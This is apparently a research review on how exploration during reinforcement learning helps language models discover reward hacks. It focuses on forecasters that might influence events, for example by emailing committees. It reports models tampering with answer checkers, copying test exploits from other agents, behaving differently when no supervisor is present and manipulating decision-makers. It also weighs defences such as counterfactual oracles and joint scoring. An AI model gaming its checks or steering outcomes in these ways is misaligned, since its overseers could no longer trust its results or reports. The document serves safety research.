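A few examples can make an exploit much easier to discover. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models number puzzles that they could either solve or appear to solve by tampering with the files. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to exploit the puzzles.

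The researchers then trained models on 15,599 worked answers from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. About 190 of these answers (1.2%) used an exploit. At the start of reinforcement learning, the trained models still exploited almost none of the puzzles, but some learned to do so within 100 steps. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up exploiting 96.3% of the test puzzles, while the exploit rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero.

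Khalifa and colleagues set the share of cheating answers in a set of 2,000 examples to 5%, 10% or 20%. Exploitation began latest with 5%. In a small Llama model, the exploit rate eventually reached about 80% at every share, so the share affected only the timing. In a small Qwen model, the rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly half with the higher shares. A lower starting rate can therefore limit how far an exploit spreads during a run, as well as delay it.

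The examples influenced which exploit the models used. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always tampered with the check on its answer, while a smaller model that had learned without the examples changed the puzzle into one it could answer. An entropy bonus doesn't favor a particular exploit, because it makes useless rare actions more likely too. A few training examples of a forecaster intervening in an event might therefore do more than a large entropy bonus to introduce a model to actions that influence outcomes.

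### Discovery by agents that are no longer training

Agents can also discover exploits while completing tasks, without any change to their weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and tested models that had already finished training. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

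Harder games also led to more exploitation for most models. As in Prime Intellect's experiment, exploits were more common when honest play was less likely to succeed.

The planted exploit most like an outcome lever let a model change its opponent's behaviour by adding text to what the opponent read. On average, the twelve models tested used it in 3.8% of their three-game runs, and seven of them never used it. In single-player games, the models exploited programming bugs in 34.8% of runs. Roth and colleagues used different games for the two exploits, so the gap might reflect differences between the games as much as any reluctance to influence another player. Still, it is a reason not to assume that models will find ways to exert influence as easily as they find faulty code.

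#### Copying from other agents

An agent can copy an exploit from a teammate instead of discovering it alone. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to exploit tests, then showed their accepted programs to agents without this training. Some of these agents copied the exploits. On hard problems, the exploits sometimes kept passing from agent to agent after the original source had left.

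Models differed greatly in how readily they copied exploits. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed exploits in 52% of its programs after seeing three examples and in 85% after seeing ten, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

When agents can copy each other, a discovery by any one of them matters more. Suppose an exploit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt. An agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it. In a team of 100 such agents, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. If forecasting agents shared their methods, the others could copy one agent's successful attempt to influence an event, without any of them exploring more.

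### Experiments that changed exploration directly

Several studies have varied an exploration setting, but none measured how it affects the time to a rare exploit.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used a measure of token entropy as the reward. Training failed at sampling temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and each time the model's answers collapsed to very short ones. Because the model exploited the entropy measure at all three temperatures, the experiment doesn't show whether a higher temperature helps a model find an exploit it would otherwise miss.

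*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* trained language models with an entropy bonus but no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reward came from a learned model of human preferences. Entropy regularisation didn't reliably prevent exploitation of that reward, and it correlated with when exploitation began. Methods with the penalty remained stable. These results fit the idea that entropy makes exploits appear sooner, but the missing penalty could also explain them.

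Golechha and colleagues varied that penalty directly and found that models learned exploits faster when it was smaller. Their prompts described the exploits, so the models did not have to discover them from scratch. A smaller penalty also gives the reward more influence over the policy, which would speed up reinforcement even if it did not help models discover exploits.

The evidence from an older family of agents is only correlational. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classified how exploits developed under different training algorithms. With A3C, 34% of the patterns began suddenly, compared with an average of 24%. The paper links this to A3C's aggressive exploration, but A3C differs from the other algorithms in several ways, and an exploit that spreads suddenly does not necessarily start early.

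*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the closest work on novelty, penalizes unusual-looking answers when picking the best of several finished ones. The reasoning is that a reward model is most likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar answers. If so, a novelty bonus would push a model towards answers where the reward model is easiest to exploit. But the method only chooses between finished answers, so it doesn't show how a novelty reward would change training.

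### When the exploit is the easy strategy

In the most direct test, an entropy bonus made almost no difference. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, for language models. In one game, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is supposed to complete laps of a course. In another, an agent can take a shortcut that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present.

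Before training, the small models scored poorly and showed no sign of the exploits. During training, they quickly learned to move the boat back and forth over one arrow tile and to take the shortcut. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 did not stop these exploits, and a weight of 0.1 made the models write nonsense. Çağatan and Zhao argue that a bonus on individual tokens varies the model's wording, but the model needs to commit to a different plan.

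A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas made it explore more at first, which delayed the unsafe strategy. The model still adopted that strategy once it had found the shortcut.

This is consistent with the discovery account, because the exploits were easy to find and the intended strategies were rare. In the boat game, no small model sampled a full lap. The intended strategy disappeared through the same process that can make a rare lever disappear while a model learns to forecast. Exploration favours whatever the model isn't already doing, so its effect depends on which strategy the model finds first.

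Honest forecasting is likely to be the easy strategy for a forecasting model. If the model quickly learned to earn good scores that way, it might settle into searching and estimating before it ever tried to influence an event. Influencing events would then be the harder strategy to find, like the full lap for the boat, and exploration could help the model discover it.

Even with more exploration, the models might not have learned the intended strategy in these games. A much larger Qwen model that completed laps without this training earned an observed reward of 24.1, barely more than the roughly 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth. When the supervisor was absent, the shortcut earned more than the safe route. So even if training had sampled the intended behaviour, the rewards would have reinforced it little or no more than the exploit.

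#### Do models with less variety exploit more?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims that models with lower entropy are more prone to exploitation. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on human preferences at three settings of β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. They then used reinforcement learning with a learned reward model and compared the reward model's scores with the trained model's accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of damage, which adds up the periods when the scores ran ahead of accuracy, rose from 31 at the lowest β to 43 at the middle setting and 146 at the highest.

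Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β narrows the model's range of answers, leaving it fewer ways to improve at the real task, so it exploits errors in the reward model. But the starting entropies were almost identical at all three settings, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the model with the highest β gained a little entropy during reinforcement learning. Differences this small are unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold rise in damage.

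The ordering of the experiment's three results is weak evidence, because three results in random order would line up from lowest to highest one time in six. β also set the penalty during reinforcement learning, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but its proof shows that entropy rises.

Exploration could still help policies discover exploits even if low entropy is reliably linked to exploitation. A learned reward model can make small errors on many answers, and a policy can exploit them gradually without finding one rare action. Low entropy could also result from exploitation, because once a model has found a reliable exploit, training makes it less likely to try anything else.

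In Khalifa and colleagues' results, randomness at test time sometimes made a known exploit less frequent. The Qwen model that exploited 96.3% of puzzles was always choosing its most likely next token. At a sampling temperature of 1, its rate fell to 85.0%. The smaller model that had learned its exploit without examples hardly changed, from 60.7% to 60.0%. An entropy bonus can similarly make a model pull a known lever less often. Researchers who counted exploits only at the end of training could therefore conclude that entropy protects against them, even if it had helped the model find them sooner.

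## Can training keep exploration and stop the lever from being learned?

Training can keep exploration without teaching the model to use a lever if it makes the lever unavailable, keeps the model from sampling it, or stops the reward from reinforcing it. Each approach blocks some levers and misses others. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on a forecaster that is scored on outcomes and trained with an exploration bonus.

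| Method | Condition it removes | Lever it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on resolved events | Availability | Levers the model meets later | Forecasts that allow for their own effects |
| Withhold the scored forecasts | Availability | Emails sent before the forecast | Reward on most questions |
| Reward novelty only in reasoning | Sampling | Actions that the reasoning suggests | New ways to use tools |
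| Restrict the actions | Sampling | The published forecast | Tools and explanations |
| Cap or fade the bonus | Sampling | Levers found early | Late exploration |
| Stay near a trusted policy | Sampling and reinforcement | Levers the trusted policy already uses | Rare but useful skills |
| Treat outcomes as fixed | Reinforcement | Self-fulfilling forecasts | Reinforcement of better searches |
| Score forecasters against each other | Reinforcement | Actions that competitors can't see | A second forecaster and a list of options |

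### Training where the forecaster can't change the event

A forecaster that trains on resolved questions can explore freely because its actions cannot change events that have already happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on real events that resolve after a long delay and outside the model's control. Whether a model could influence such events before they resolve depends on what tools it has and who reads its forecasts.

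For open events, developers can withhold the forecasts that they score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual Oracle, where an Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. On a small random share of questions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. On all other questions the reward is zero, and people read the answer only after the episode has ended. If E is 1 when the answer is withheld and 0 otherwise, then

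reward = E × score of the forecast

Published forecasts receive no reward, so the best forecast is the event's probability in a world where nobody reads the forecast. An entropy bonus could therefore make the forecasts vary widely without teaching the model which ones sway the public. A curiosity bonus for surprising public reactions would restore the incentive to influence the public.

This protection covers only the answer. An email that the forecaster sends while researching a question can change the event even if nobody sees the forecast, so developers would have to withhold every message too. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second Oracle the same question when the first Oracle's answer is withheld, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second's answer. GRPO samples several forecasts of the same event, so developers would have to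 withhold all of them.

#### What the forecaster doesn't learn

A model cannot learn the effects of its forecasts if they are withheld during training. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, each company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6.

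The network's error fell to zero on withheld forecasts but not on published ones. Even forecasts that would be perfect if withheld would have a mean squared error of about 19 once people read them. More training wouldn't help, because the network never learns from the results of published forecasts. Training only on resolved events has the same drawback if people later act on the forecasts.

A forecast can be useful even if publishing it makes it wrong. In the hospital example, where extra care cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%, a forecast of 90% prompts the hospital to provide that care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of risks should generally prevent what they predict in this way.

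But withholding such a forecast can do harm. If the hospital withheld one forecast in twenty for 1,000 of these patients, 50 would miss the extra care, leading to about 35 more deaths. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design that withholds forecasts only in the planning world, the model of events that the system uses to choose its answer. Every patient then gets a forecast, but its quality depends on how well the planning world represents what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

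#### Habits that carry over

Exploration during training on resolved events may also leave the model with habits that affect later training on open events. The outcome reward on resolved events neither encourages nor discourages sending an email. In the earlier example with α equal to β, the entropy bonus made every rare action about 91 times as common. If the model then trained on open events with 2,048 rollouts a step, it would first pull the lever after about 5 steps on average instead of 490. Training for a while without the bonus, but with the penalty for leaving the reference policy, would make those actions less common again.

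### Limiting what exploration reaches

Developers who train on open events can direct exploration away from the lever by rewarding novelty in the model's reasoning but not in its tool calls, messages or forecasts. The bonus would then no longer help the model find useful new actions, such as consulting an unusual database. The model might also still find levers that begin as ideas. If it sometimes thinks of emailing a committee and then does so, a bonus that tripled how often it had the idea would also triple how often it sent the email, even though the email itself earned no bonus.

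Removing the email tool is more reliable. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a stricter limit, a low-bandwidth Oracle that can choose only from a list of answers its developers consider safe. They suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. Each reward must also depend on a single answer, so that the model gains nothing from a series of individually harmless answers that together do harm.

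Such a limit reduces a forecaster's accuracy only slightly. Five bits can encode 32 evenly spaced probabilities, and rounding to the nearest one adds about 0.0001 to the average Brier loss. But users would lose any explanation of the forecast.

However, even with a very short list of answers, the model can still use the published forecast as a lever. Suppose the model can answer only 0% or 100% about the earlier event, which has a 30% chance if the published forecast is below 50% and a 95% chance otherwise. The average loss is 0.30 for answering 0% and 0.05 for answering 100%. With only two answers to try, the model would sample the better one almost at once, so a shorter list can make this kind of lever easier to find. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend low-bandwidth Oracles for questions whose best answer stays the same when people know it. This question doesn't qualify, because the best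 answer is 0% if the public sees no forecast and 100% if it does.

#### Smaller bonuses and stronger penalties

A cap on the bonus, like the one Dai and colleagues use, keeps novelty from outweighing the task reward, but it doesn't reduce the reward for using a working lever. Fading the bonus shortens the time in which exploration can find the lever. Suppose a 500-step run has 2,048 rollouts a step, and a bonus raises the chance of finding the lever in each rollout from 10^-7 to 10^-6 for the first 100 steps only. The chance of discovery during the run is about 25%, compared with 64% if the bonus lasts throughout and 10% without it. Fading the bonus also reduces exploration late in training, when the model may be ready for harder tasks. Use of a lever found early can still spread. Similarly, reordering the problems delayed exploits in coding models but didn't prevent them.

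A strong penalty for moving away from a trusted policy can hold a lever down even after the model has discovered it. The earlier formula for a two-way choice gives these final rates for a lever that raises the reward by 0.1925:

| Penalty β | Entropy bonus α | Lever that starts at 0.0001% | Lever that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.005% | 32% |
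| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 41% |

The penalty works best on levers that the trusted policy almost never pulls. Adding an entropy bonus undoes part of this protection. In the last row, the bonus makes the rarer lever about 145 times as common as in the row above. The penalty also suppresses useful skills. If a better way of checking sources started out as rare as a lever and raised the reward by the same amount, the model would use it just as rarely.

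### Holding the outcome fixed

Other methods let the model sample the lever but give it no credit for changing the event. Supervised training does this by treating the recorded outcome as a constant. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows where such training can settle. With f(p) for the event's chance after a forecast of p, a forecast p* is stable if

p* gives the highest score(p, f(p*)) of any forecast p

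The chance f(p*) stays fixed while the forecaster looks for a better p. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast is that chance, so p* = f(p*). A stable forecast is therefore self-consistent, meaning it matches the probability it brings about.

The simplest way to find one is to replace each forecast with the chance it produced. If the public adds five points to an event's chance for every ten points the forecast is above 60%, a forecast of 100% gives the event an 80% chance, so the next forecast is 80%. The next two are 70% and 65%, and the series approaches 60%.

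The same procedure would correct the published forecasts in the company experiment. A forecast of 6 would rise to 7.8, then to 8.9, and approach 10.5, where it would match what the company makes. That forecast would be accurate but self-fulfilling, because the company would have made only 6 if nobody had read a forecast.

If several forecasts are self-consistent, the model's initial forecast can determine which one it settles on. In the bank example, training can end at either 10% or 90%, so a bank may fail because the model started above 60% instead of below it.

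Exploration can change where the forecast ends up here, although it doesn't restore the incentive to influence the event. If published forecasts of the bank run varied around their average with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the dividing line would move from 60% to about 62%. A forecaster with an average forecast of 61% would then drift towards the low forecast instead of the high one. Random variation could also move a forecaster across the line.

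This method is difficult to apply to a language model's searches and reasoning. The developer can differentiate the score with respect to the final probability while holding the outcome constant. But the searches and reasoning are sampled text, which a policy gradient reinforces according to whatever reward followed, including reward from influencing the outcome. Training only the final probability would avoid this problem but would not reinforce better searches.

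#### A test with an entropy bonus

Developers can keep using reinforcement learning while holding part of the world fixed by retraining in rounds. They deploy a policy, record how the world responds to it and train the next policy in a fixed copy of that world. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) tested this approach with an entropy bonus, though the agent made no forecasts.

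In their simulation, an agent chose among four actions in each of five states. The reward for an action equalled the deployed policy's probability of choosing it. A policy that chose evenly earned 0.25 a step, while one that always chose the same action earned 1. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.5 raised the even policy's total to 0.94 and left the other at 1.

Retraining started at the even policy and stayed there. In a world fixed to that policy, every action earned 0.25, so the agent gained nothing by favouring any of them. A perturbation method, which compared slightly altered policies, each in the world it produced, found policies that scored higher both with and without the bonus.

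The entropy bonus therefore didn't lead the retrained agent to use its influence. This is limited evidence, because retraining started at the policy that the bonus favours. Chen and Huang also prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough entropy bonus ensures that any policy the full gradient can't improve is the best policy overall. The bonus can thus keep an agent that does measure its own influence from getting stuck before it finds the best way to use that influence.

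Retraining in a fixed world also doesn't block every lever. It holds constant how the world responds to the deployed policy, but the agent's individual actions still have effects. If sending an email persuades a committee in the fixed world, training will reinforce sending it. To block that lever, the developer has to hold the event's outcome fixed as well.

#### Changing what the forecast is scored against

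Nobody knows the true chance of most real events, but in a simulator the developer may know it and can score forecasts against it instead of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* illustrates the choice with a die. A developer can compare a forecast of rolling a six with the result, 0 or 1, or with the known chance of 1/6. If p is the forecast and q is the event's current chance, scoring against the known chance gives a reward of −(p − q)². This leaves out the unpredictability term q(1 − q), so an accurate forecaster gains nothing by raising the chance from 60% to 95%.

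A different scoring rule can help with real yes-or-no events if developers know how strongly the public might respond. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as developers like to a self-consistent one, but the penalties become very uneven. With the public that moves five points for every ten, a rule that keeps the forecast within one point of the resulting chance would penalize a small mistake near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%.

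Such a rule would still give some self-consistent forecasts higher scores than others, and exploration could help a forecaster find the highest-scoring one. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring works with real outcomes and several forecasters. Each one predicts what would happen under every option open to a decision-maker. The score of forecaster i out of n is

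S_i = s(p_i,a, q_a) − [sum of s(p_j,a, q_a) over the other forecasters] ÷ (n − 1)

Here a is the option that the decision-maker takes, p_i,a is forecaster i's forecast for that option, q_a is the true chance and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. (In practice, the observed outcome replaces q_a.) With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first one's average score is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

Under joint scoring, making the event easier to predict helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an advantage. Context swapping also removes the benefit of influence, but it needs separate copies of the environment, whereas joint scoring can use a single real event.

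The hospital example shows why one forecaster isn't enough. An honest forecaster would predict a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The hospital would then provide the care, and the forecaster's average Brier reward would be −0.16. If the forecaster instead claimed a 95% risk with the care, the hospital would withhold it. The average reward would rise to −0.09, because outcomes are easier to predict when 90% of patients die than when 20% do. The false forecast would never be scored, because the patients wouldn't receive the care.

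Now suppose two forecasters both make the false claim, and each scores zero. If one switches to an honest forecast of 20%, and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, the patients get the care. The honest forecaster then gains 0.5625 on average, and the other loses the same amount.

Hudson proves that this kind of competition leads the decision-maker to the option it prefers, and that among symmetric scoring rules only this zero-sum form can do so. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances. The options must also be detailed enough, because a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose might still order a cheaper dish after a gloomy forecast. Detailed options can make the list long, but a search that repeatedly halves it can handle 1,000 options in about ten comparisons.

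#### Preventing and removing manipulation

Hudson tested joint scoring in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. Training sent gradients directly through each forecast's effect on the choice, so finding the models' influence didn't depend on sampling. Hudson describes no exploration bonus.

Without joint scoring, the models became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Pretraining on historical data made no major difference, which suggests that it doesn't stop a model from learning to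 steer decisions once later training rewards doing so.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker and compared three ways to reduce the manipulation. The first stopped gradients from passing through the decision. The second scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts, and worked about as well. The third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to produce two different forecasts from the same model and score them against each other. Dropout reduced manipulation faster and further than stopping the gradients, and gave the decision-maker better results.

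It isn't clear why different forecasts helped. Hudson's 2024 preprint suggests that they led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions during training. The 2025 version suggests that they gave the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get an action chosen, which got training unstuck. If the first explanation is right, some kinds of exploration might help remove manipulation. Neither version tests this by varying exploration on its own.

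#### When exploration gives one forecaster an advantage

Too much variation in the forecasts would make decisions worse. Suppose two forecasters' predictions each vary by ten points around the truth, and two treatments differ by five points. A hospital that acted on the more favourable forecast for each treatment would choose the worse treatment about a third of the time. To encourage honesty about every option, Hudson also considers a rule that favours options on which the forecasters disagree. Even slight noise makes the selections under that rule random, so it would work poorly with an entropy bonus.

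Exploration could also break the assumption that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose one forecaster emails the decision-maker and raises an event's chance from 60% to 95%. If its competitor doesn't know about the email and still forecasts 60%, the first forecaster gains 0.1225 by forecasting 95%, the same advantage as in a GRPO group with a shared outcome. Joint scoring would then reinforce the email along with the better forecast. Developers could prevent this by showing each forecaster what the other has done before either forecasts. Both would then forecast 95%, so neither would gain from the email.
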